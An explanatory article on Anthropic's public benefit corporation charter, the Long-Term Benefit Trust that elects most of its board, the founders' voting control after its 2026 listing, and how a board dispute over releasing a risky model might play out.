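# Anthropic's public benefit charter and the trust that elects most of its board

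## What Delaware law and Anthropic's charter require

Anthropic is an American AI company, best known for its Claude models. Seven co-founders set it up in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic has added two unusual arrangements. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

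A Delaware company begins when its organisers file a certificate of incorporation, or charter, with the state. The charter sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes each class carries. Shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and supervises the chief executive. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, which require them to inform themselves before deciding and not to put their own interests first. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained that directors are tied to investors because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them, and because companies often pay directors in stock.

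Lawyers have long argued over whether directors of an ordinary company may put anyone else's welfare ahead of stockholders' returns. In July 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled on the question in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026) quotes the court as holding that directors of traditional corporations must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization". Stavros Gadinis, who teaches law at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In his example, the offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public square. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations.

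Anthropic's founders wanted that freedom, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a paper by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as the company's outside lawyers. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, and that the laws and norms restraining other powerful technologies did not yet restrain AI companies. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, so they needed a form that could pay investors. In 2023, Anthropic made the case in economic terms, arguing that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the costs it imposes on them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. Both accounts were written after the fact by the company or its lawyers.

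### The purpose clause

Delaware requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The company soon replaced those words with "the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the two versions using filings that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state, and found the newer wording in every later document up to 2024. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) quotes the same clause after the September 2026 charter amendment, and the cover of Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), repeats it almost word for word.

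The change dropped three named kinds of improvement and added a time horizon. The new wording gives directors a textual reason to accept losses now for the sake of later benefits, but it could equally support accepting risks now for the same purpose. Both versions make *developing* advanced AI part of the public benefit, so a director who wanted to stop development would have to base the argument on the word "responsibly" or on humanity's long-term interest. Neither version sets a safety threshold or specifies when the company must hold a model back.

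Anthropic's public statements of its mission mostly match the charter, with small differences. The 2023 announcement described the mission as "developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", leaving out "responsibly", though it included the idea when describing the charter itself. Ortutay quotes a more ambitious line from the company's regulatory filings, about striving to "help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI. Unlike the charter, which describes a way of running a business, that line describes a safe outcome for the world. Only the charter's wording is part of the directors' legal duty. Ortutay notes that Google printed its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force.

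### The balancing duty

According to Practical Law, Delaware created the PBC in August 2013 by adding a subchapter to its general corporation statute. The current text, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, runs from section 361 to section 368. Ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where the subchapter adds to it or changes it. The subchapter also requires the charter's heading, stock certificates and notices of shareholder meetings to identify the company as a PBC.

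Under the balancing duty in Section 365(a), the board "shall manage or direct" the company in a way that balances shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit in the charter. The statute does not rank or weight the three.

Under Section 365(b), a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Anthropic's purpose clause names humanity as its beneficiary, but people can't sue a director for neglecting the clause unless they are shareholders. When directors balance competing interests, they satisfy their duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test protects an informed, disinterested decision even if most sensible people would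 have decided otherwise, provided that one might have agreed with the board.

A board might have to decide whether to release a model that could help attackers break into computer networks. If the directors read the safety evaluations, ask about the people at risk, consider the revenue and then vote to release, a court would almost certainly leave the decision alone, provided none of them has a personal stake beyond the ordinary. It would also leave alone a vote to withhold the model, even if that cost billions of dollars. The same test applies whether shareholders think the board was too cautious or too reckless.

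Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest unless it would do so at an ordinary company. A director with a fortune in Anthropic shares can therefore vote on a profitable release and keep the statute's protection. Absent a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under charter clauses that shield directors from damages or under the rules on reimbursing their legal costs. A company can opt out of this rule in its charter. Where the usual shielding clause is in place, shareholders who proved a failure to balance could ask a court to order or forbid an action, but they would have little prospect of winning damages from the directors.

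### The statement every two years

A PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. Under Section 366, the statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board therefore chooses the standards and assesses its own performance against them. A charter or bylaws may require more frequent statements, publication or an outside standard, but the statute requires none of these.

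Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Gadinis worries more about disclosure. He credits Anthropic with setting rules for itself and explaining its decisions, but thinks it is weakest at monitoring because insiders often hide failures.

It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever published a benefit statement. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the prospectus cover mentions one. A PBC formed in 2021 should have sent its shareholders at least two before November 2026, but the law allowed it to keep them private, so the lack of a public copy would not show a breach. Keeping the statements private will be harder now that anyone can become a shareholder by buying one share. Shareholders who bought at the listing are due a statement by November 2028.

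### Leaving the form

Section 363 of Delaware's PBC law once required two-thirds of the outstanding voting shares to approve a charter amendment that removed the public benefit, which made it hard to stop being a PBC. The contents list in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) includes a section 363 on "votes required" for certain amendments and mergers. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), which reflects that year's amendments, the section covers only nonprofit corporations, which may not merge with a PBC.

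Under the general rule for charter amendments, which now applies, the board proposes a change and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting power must approve it, unless the charter sets a higher threshold. The founders' 50.1% would seem to meet that minimum without any other shareholder's vote, but a board with a majority chosen by the Trust would have to propose the amendment first. The PBC statute no longer makes amendment harder, so any stronger protection has to come from Anthropic's own documents.

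### Who can sue

Only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires them to have a minimum holding. In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. In a listed PBC, they must own at least 2% or shares with a market value of at least $2 million, whichever is less, on the day they sue. Open Casebook's *Public Benefit Corporations* notes that ordinary shareholder suits on a company's behalf have no minimum holding.

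The listing greatly changed the figures for Anthropic. The company sold its shares at $83 each, according to ABC News' *Anthropic announces price of $83 per share for IPO* (2026). The amended prospectus listed 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

| Rule, applied at $83 a share | Shares needed | Value |
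|---|---|---|
| Private PBC: 2% of outstanding shares | about 261.7 million | about $21.7 billion |
| Listed PBC: $2 million in shares, if less than 2% | about 24,100 | $2 million |

The share count fits the other reporting. At $78 a share, the upper end of the planned range, it yields the top valuation of $1.02 trillion that the Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026) gave before pricing. The figure of about $1.5 trillion in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) is "fully diluted", so it also counts shares the company has promised but not yet issued. Section 367 counts only outstanding shares. Bot Mutiny could not confirm that the count includes a $26 billion private sale of stock to business partners. If it doesn't, adding that stock would raise the 2% figure by about half a billion dollars but would not change the $2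 million figure.

So a foundation, a wealthy individual or a group of small investors can now meet an ownership threshold that only very large investors could have met before. But section 367 leaves the other conditions for suing on a company's behalf in force, and under Delaware's general rules the plaintiffs must normally have held stock when the board made the decision they are challenging. They must then show, under section 365(b), that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that no sensible person could have agreed with them. Showing that directors were uninformed is hard when the board keeps good minutes.

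There may be no board decision to challenge. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. If executives decide, a plaintiff has to argue that the directors supervised them badly, which is usually harder to prove.

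Stockholders who want Anthropic to slow down also have a weak motive to sue, because they would have to pay for a case that may lower the value of their own shares if it succeeds. Investors who want it to move faster have the ordinary financial reason to sue, and the duty covers their interests as well.

Outsiders who want to sue must use a law other than Delaware's balancing duty. On 12 November 2026, a week before the listing, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The caption of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites California's law against unfair business practices and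 does not mention Delaware's balancing duty. As evidence, the groups use Anthropic's prospectus, including its warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. No court had ruled by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

The Delaware duty would have been of little use to these plaintiffs. It does not apply to Google or Meta, which are not PBCs. To enforce it against Anthropic, which was still private on the day they filed, they would have needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion at the company's last private valuation.

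### Constraint or latitude

Lawyers who accept all of this still disagree about what the duty means, and some read it as permission. Morley and colleagues write that the PBC form "allows" a board to pursue the public benefit alongside profit. In 2023, Anthropic described the benefit of the form as "legal latitude". By October 2026, although the statute had not changed, Anthropic was telling investors in its prospectus that it is "required to balance" the three interests.

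The later description fits the statute's wording better. The statute uses "shall", and Gadinis quotes the *Drakes Landing* court as holding that PBC directors "must balance stockholder pecuniary interests with the interests of other stakeholders". A board that resolved to consider only profit would break the law. Because directors' protection depends on making an informed decision, they also have a reason to ask for evidence about harms to outsiders, which creates records that a court could later examine. The casebook also makes a reputational argument that by choosing the PBC form, managers signal a "credible commitment" to a more public-minded business.

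The sceptics' best reply is that a duty to balance interests rules out very little if it doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets. Directors who record that they considered humanity's long-term benefit have complied even if they then choose the profitable course. Fortune (2026) reported a related argument from Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, that OpenAI's conversion to a PBC in October 2025 does not solve the underlying problem in its governance. There is little experience to test either side's view, because the few listed PBCs, including the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic.

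Defenders of the form can answer that latitude is valuable. In the Twitter example, it removes the shareholders' strongest legal means of challenging directors who refuse a lucrative offer, but this helps only if the directors want to refuse. The sceptics have the stronger argument about outcomes, even though the text is against them: the duty can force a board to consider the public interest but rarely to act on it. Anthropic conceded much of this in 2023, when it wrote that the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to other stakeholders or align their incentives with the public's. It gave this as its reason for creating a trust with the power to choose directors.

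## How the Trust came to elect most of the board

Under PBC law, directors may turn down a profitable deal for the public's sake, but the shareholders who wanted the deal can vote them out at the next election. Anthropic responded by adding a shareholder with no interest in profit, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove certain directors. In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder" and predicted that directors who answered to both it and investors would have a reason to balance the interests of both.

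The Trust acts through the directors its trustees choose. The trustees can also advise the company, but they cannot order it to delay a model or spend more on security. Anthropic had extreme events in mind and did not expect the trustees to involve themselves in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. It wanted its leaders to have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even when a rival might reach the market first.

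### A trust with a purpose and no beneficiaries

Anthropic planned for a body like the Trust from the start. The documents for its first large funding round, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Before then, the company looked for trustees and worked with outside lawyers, including Morley and colleagues, to test the legal structure for weaknesses. In May 2023, when it closed its third round (the Series C), it amended its charter to create the Class T stock for the committee's successor, the Trust. It also created a board seat for the Series C and later investors.

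An ordinary trust holds property for named people, who can sue the trustees for mismanaging it. Delaware law also permits purpose trusts, which exist to further an aim and have no beneficiaries. This Trust has the same aim as the company. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic combine profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. Since no beneficiary can hold the trustees to that aim, Morley and colleagues explain, the Trust Agreement gives that power to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to the general public.

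The trustees own no Anthropic stock and take no share of its profits. According to Anthropic, they are paid only for their time and service. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the sitting trustees have elected new ones. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before each appointment, so the people the Trust oversees can comment on who joins it but can't vote. Terms last one year, which makes it easy to drop an inattentive trustee but also means that a trustee who disagrees with the others needs their support every year to stay.

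Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or when the burden of a request would far outweigh its value. The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain actions. According to Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the company had to give five calendar days' notice before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total votes. He thought he would prefer a threshold of 2%. By October 2026, according to loops, the notice rights also covered the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Notice is weaker than a veto, because trustees who object have to act through the directors they elect. Within five days they could contact a director, but they would have very little time to replace one.

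Other companies have given trusts and foundations much more than Anthropic gave its Trust. Under "steward-ownership", people committed to a company's purpose control it but cannot take its value for themselves, and the body that represents them often holds the equity or all the votes. In 2022, the owners of the clothing company Patagonia put all of its voting stock into a purpose trust and gave the rest, about 98% of the shares, to a non-profit. At the German engineering company Bosch, a charitable foundation owns most of the equity and a separate body holds most of the votes. The Trust's Class T stock has no economic rights and no part in the general shareholder vote, according to Anthropic's prospectus. These limits left room for outside investors, who have put in many billions of dollars and expect a return. They also leave the Trust with no dividends to fund its work and no vote on a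 merger that goes to shareholders.

### One seat, then two, then a majority

The board had five seats in 2023. The Trust was to elect one director, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. It phased this in because the structure was experimental and it wanted to be able to correct it. It also argued that a young company often works best with simple governance and needs more checks as it matures and affects more people.

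The charter set the final step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. The company raised the money quickly, which moved the date forward to November 2024. The board must therefore have made its determination in about March 2024, when Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. The Trust gained the right to fill a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November, according to Stein-Perlman.

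The trustees used these rights slowly. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman (2024) cited a report by the news site Vox that the Trust would elect a fifth director in autumn 2023, and complained that Anthropic had never disclosed whether this happened. The Trust had not elected anyone that autumn. Later in the month that Stein-Perlman's piece appeared, Anthropic announced that Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, had joined the board.

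The Trust itself elected Kreps. The company said so when it announced his appointment, and the Trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, counted him among the Trust's appointments in a January 2026 statement (Anthropic, 2026). Kreps joined the board about eight months later than planned, and the company did not explain the delay in its announcement. One reader of Stein-Perlman's post suspected that the company had rushed the announcement to save face, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence or was prompted by questions inside the company.

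Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, left the board when Kreps joined, so it stayed at four members and Kreps appeared to have replaced him. According to Stein-Perlman, Kreps took a new fifth seat, and the Trust was due to fill Muehlhauser's seat later. In May 2025, the Trust elected its second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, ten months after it gained the right to do so.

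| Director | On the board, to October 2026 | Who filled the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Throughout | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei, president | Throughout | Common shareholders at first; possibly the Trust's seat from November 2024 |
| Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy | Until May 2024 | Probably Open Philanthropy, until the Trust's turn came |
| Yasmin Razavi, Spark Capital | Since May 2024 or earlier | Preferred shareholders (investors) |
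| Jay Kreps, Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 | The Trust |
| Reed Hastings, Netflix | Since May 2025 | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell, formerly of Microsoft and General Motors | Since February 2026 | Probably the Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, Novartis | Since April 2026 | The Trust |

In 2026 the board grew to seven, so a majority required four directors. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's appointment had given Trust-appointed directors that majority. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of the four. The company did not name the fourth, who could be either of two directors.

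By elimination, loops counts Liddell as the remaining Trust appointee, assuming that common shareholders fill both Amodeis' seats. Commenters on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* thought Daniela Amodei was more likely. On their account, her seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and the trustees left her in it. But the Trust would then already have had three of the five directors when Hastings joined in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that the Trust's appointees "now make up a majority", so Liddell fits better. If the commenters were right, the majority of April 2026 consisted of three outsiders and one of the founders they were supposed to oversee.

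By either count, Anthropic kept its public promise a year early. But the announcement came seventeen months after November 2024, when the charter gave the Trust the right to elect a majority of the board.

The majority lasted just over five weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May 2026, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders. When the board ties, the chief executive casts the deciding vote unless he has a conflict of interest, so during those months Dario Amodei could have settled any question that split the two groups. The prospectus promises the Trust a majority of the *authorised* seats, and an empty seat still counts towards that majority. Under the prospectus, shareholders elect the other directors in a general vote, and the founders receive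 50.1% of that vote through a special share issued immediately before the offering closes.

### The trustees

The Trust has had trouble filling its own seats too. By the dates below, it last had all five trustees in December 2023.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Served |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | 2023 to January 2026 |
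| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute | 2023 to December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Since June 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment; former California Supreme Court justice | January to August 2026 |
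| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist | Since October 2026 |
| Vacant | | Since August 2026 |

Matheny left to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. For more than a year after that, three trustees held the power to elect a majority of the board or were about to receive it. The number of trustees fell to three again in January 2026, and once more in August.

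The August vacancy arose because Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He had been a trustee for about seven months. No public evidence suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee. But the Trust's independence rests on its trustees having no financial stake in the company, and a trustee who owns no shares can still hope for a senior job there. This is a practical concern because trustees serve one-year terms and often leave.

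### Safety expertise and effective altruism

Many of Anthropic's early overseers came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members treat catastrophe from AI as a leading concern. Robinson ran one of the movement's central organisations and later headed another, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shah had worked at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close links to the movement, and Muehlhauser worked for one of the movement's main funders. Early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a prominent donor to AI safety work, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then the movement's best-known billionaire, whose group invested $580 million in non-voting stock in 2022.

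Shah is the only trustee left from that group. The other trustees in October 2026 came from national security, central banking and physics, and the newer directors came from large public companies. Anthropic has explained each choice by the newcomer's field and has not presented the changes as a move away from effective altruism. In January 2026, it announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, thanked both, and mentioned the movement only in Robinson's job title. The workforce may have changed less than the Trust. According to the critical essay *Anthropic is untrustworthy*, the company's internal culture is still broadly effective-altruist.

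The Trust also lost technical knowledge in the change. In 2024, Stein-Perlman called it "maybe quite concerning" that its two AI safety experts, Matheny and Christiano, had left and that it was appointing people from outside the field to the board. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise, but Anthropic's July 2026 summary of their actual experience listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics, not AI safety. Stubbs, who joined afterwards, uses AI in his research every day but is known for studying the expansion of the universe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

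Anthropic has said that the effects of transformative AI reach well beyond technology. When Fontaine joined, it cited the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. When the trustees appointed Bernanke, Daniela Amodei said in a company statement that his judgment would help Anthropic anticipate how advanced AI affects workforces and economies. Kahn reported that she praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

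There is a good case for appointing trustees like Bernanke. The trustees' main task is to pick directors and judge whether they are doing their job, and a former head of a central bank has probably had more practice at that than most alignment researchers. Bernanke has also shown concern about the worst outcomes by endorsing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI.

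Anthropic justified the Trust in 2023 by pointing to extreme events, such as a dispute over whether a new model is too dangerous to release. The trustees would then have to decide whether the company's safety tests were convincing, and none of the four in office in October 2026 had made a career of evaluating such tests. The directors they oversee have much the same limitation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) describes Liddell as a seasoned finance executive who helped take General Motors public. Narasimhan has the closest experience, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators require proof of safety before a sale. He and the other outside directors depend largely on the Amodeis and their staff for evidence about a model's dangers.

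## Who can block, overrule or rewrite the Trust

The trustees can choose directors only while the rules behind the Class T share stay in place. Before the listing, those rules were split between the charter, which anyone could get from the state of Delaware, and the Trust Agreement, a separate contract that Anthropic kept private. The agreement governs the trustees and sets out how the Trust can change.

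### The charter's protections before the listing

Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the 2024 voting requirements for amending the charter's sections on the Trust. Either the founders, the Series A investors (who joined the first large funding round, in 2021) and the other preferred shareholders each had to consent as a group, or a very large share of all the votes had to favor the change. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

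| Votes needed | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group route: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Group route: Series A stock | Majority | 50% |
| Group route: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Alternative route: all general votes, without the Trust's | 75% | 85% |

Investors in the Series A round, which Jaan Tallinn led, had unusual influence. If holders of more than half of the Series A stock refused, the group route was unavailable and only the 85% route remained.

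Either route also required at least 75% of the board to agree. On a board of five, that means four directors, so at least two of the three elected by the Trust would have had to vote to weaken it. On a full board of seven, it means six, including at least three of the Trust's four. This requirement was probably the stronger protection, as long as the trustees had filled the Trust's seats with people willing to defend it.

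### Could shareholders make the Trust powerless?

In 2023, Anthropic wrote that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues called this a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees. But loops found no clause in the September 2026 charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's consent. The failsafe therefore had to be in the Trust Agreement, as Stein-Perlman had suspected.

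On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman worried that a few profit-minded investors with enough votes could rewrite or abolish the Trust as soon as it did something they disliked. They might never need to use that power, because trustees who knew about it would avoid provoking them. He thought Amazon and Google might already hold a large fraction of the shares. He also took Anthropic's secrecy about the percentage as evidence that it looked bad, since publishing it would otherwise do the company little harm. One reader imagined an activist investor who buys enough shares to reach the threshold, installs managers who care only about profit, and sells once the share price has risen.

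Parts of this argument have since weakened. The charter left non-voting preferred stock out of the count, and Amazon and Google held stock without general votes at the listing, so they were unlikely to supply the supermajority. Stein-Perlman had also worried about stockholders' right to enforce the Trust, but someone independent later told him that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only when trustees break the rules. He had not verified this. He never argued for giving the trustees unlimited power. Trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, and someone may need the power to intervene.

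But without knowing the thresholds, outsiders couldn't judge whether the failsafe was an emergency remedy or a constant threat to the Trust. One commenter argued that people should expect governance structures to work poorly until they see strong evidence otherwise, and that Anthropic was withholding the evidence.

The company filed the agreement with its prospectus on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, among 33 exhibits. Earlier that month, loops had also asked for a Voting Agreement that the Trust seemed to have signed and that might require it to choose directors in certain ways. Rijo's summary includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a Voting Agreement.

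### Five classes of share

The filing came near the end of a process that began on 1 June, when Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft to the US securities regulator (Anthropic, 2026). In September the company asked its shareholders to approve a special class of stock for seven founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new charter took effect when the company listed in November. The general vote, which decides most shareholder questions, is now separate from the right to elect the Class T directors.

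| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes Class T directors; no general vote | None | No expiry date |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses once fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None | Ends if the holder goes to work for a rival |
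| A | The public, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Does not convert |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |

The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, gives more of the terms. Founder control is common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic is unusual in combining a voting majority for its founders with a trust that elects most of the directors.

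The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not one of them, although Anthropic said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder", according to Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*.

Issuing more stock doesn't reduce the LLC's 50.1%, and a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion in all, whose votes count towards the remaining 49.9%. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, under proxies that Rijo describes as irrevocable.

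Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that if a majority of the seven founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 70 to 30 for a candidate, the Class F votes would also split 70 to 30. According to the prospectus, Class A investors "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote, but they would decide it if the founders failed to reach a majority.

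The Class F share has no fixed end date and would lapse only after five of the seven founders had left the LLC. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that. This may be a slight overstatement, because Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, and with it three of the board's seven seats, and the trustees would still have no authority over daily management.

### What founders and employees can do together

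The founders' 50.1% alone does not let them abolish the Trust. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would weaken that class's rights, and the Trust holds the only Class T share. Bypassing the trustees would require a provision already in the charter or a process under the Trust Agreement.

Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them. Two other accounts fit that reading, because in both the founders would need the employees' support, but they describe the employees' votes differently. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), published a month before the filing, described the employees' shares as "tie-breaker votes" on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes them as votes on specified protections. A tie-breaker would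 let employees settle a dispute between the founders and the trustees, whereas a vote on protections would let them stop the founders from removing a safeguard.

How much this protects the Trust depends on the terms. The Trust is much weaker if a bare majority of employees can dismiss trustees during a dispute than if a large supermajority must approve a permanent change to its rules. Whether employees vote in secret would also matter, because the founders include their chief executive and president. Mowshowitz's conclusion supports only the claim that founders and employees acting together have a way to bypass the trustees, not that they can reverse any decision the trustees make.

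Giving employees this role has some merit. Some of them run the company's safety tests and may know about a danger before the trustees do. In 2024 a reader of Stein-Perlman's post suggested giving more weight to employees and former employees, hoping they would balance safety and profit better than outside investors. But many of them also stand to gain from a higher share price, and anyone who leaves for a competitor loses the vote.

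### A dispute over a risky release

The trustees' ordinary way of resisting the company is to replace directors. Suppose Anthropic has a model that would earn billions of dollars but whose safety tests are troubling, and all seven directors want to release it anyway. The trustees decide to replace the directors they control with people who would vote to hold the model back.

Ortutay reports that the Trust directly elects three directors, so the trustees can replace them. The general vote fills another three seats, where the founders can keep directors who favour the release. The trustees also nominate the seventh director, but they can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control.

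Each side is therefore sure of three seats, and the result depends on the seventh.

| Seventh seat when the dispute begins | Vote after the Trust replaces its three directors |
|---|---|
| Held by a director who favours the release | 4–3 for release |
| Held by a director who turns against it | 4–3 against release |
| Empty | 3–3 |

In the example, the seventh director favours the release, so the trustees lose unless the founders' committee lets them make a change. If that director had opposed it, the founders would have lost, because their general vote does not cover the Class T seats. The trustees would do best to put a cautious person in the seventh seat well before any dispute, but they would still need the committee's consent.

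If a seat is empty, Dario Amodei could approve the release if the chief executive's tie-breaking vote survived the listing. It is unclear whether it did. Ortutay mentions only the seventh director as a possible tie-breaker, which suggests that the chief executive's tie-breaking vote may have gone, but a board of seven can still tie when a seat is empty or a director abstains.

Without the rule, a tied motion would fail, so the outcome would depend largely on which side needed the motion to pass. Three opponents could stop the release if executives needed the board's permission. But if executives could release the model on their own authority, the opponents would have to pass a motion to stop them, and three votes would not be enough. This is why it matters that Kevin Frazier doubts any explicit mandate sends such decisions to the board.

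The committee's role also depends on the founders' majority in the general vote. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose or recommend board nominees, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. Boards usually appoint their own committees, so the trustees' three new directors would probably need a fourth vote to change this one's membership.

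The phrase "elects a majority" therefore describes the Trust's power of appointment accurately but overstates its power in a dispute. The prospectus cover says the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, and the seventh seat is an important exception. Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority".

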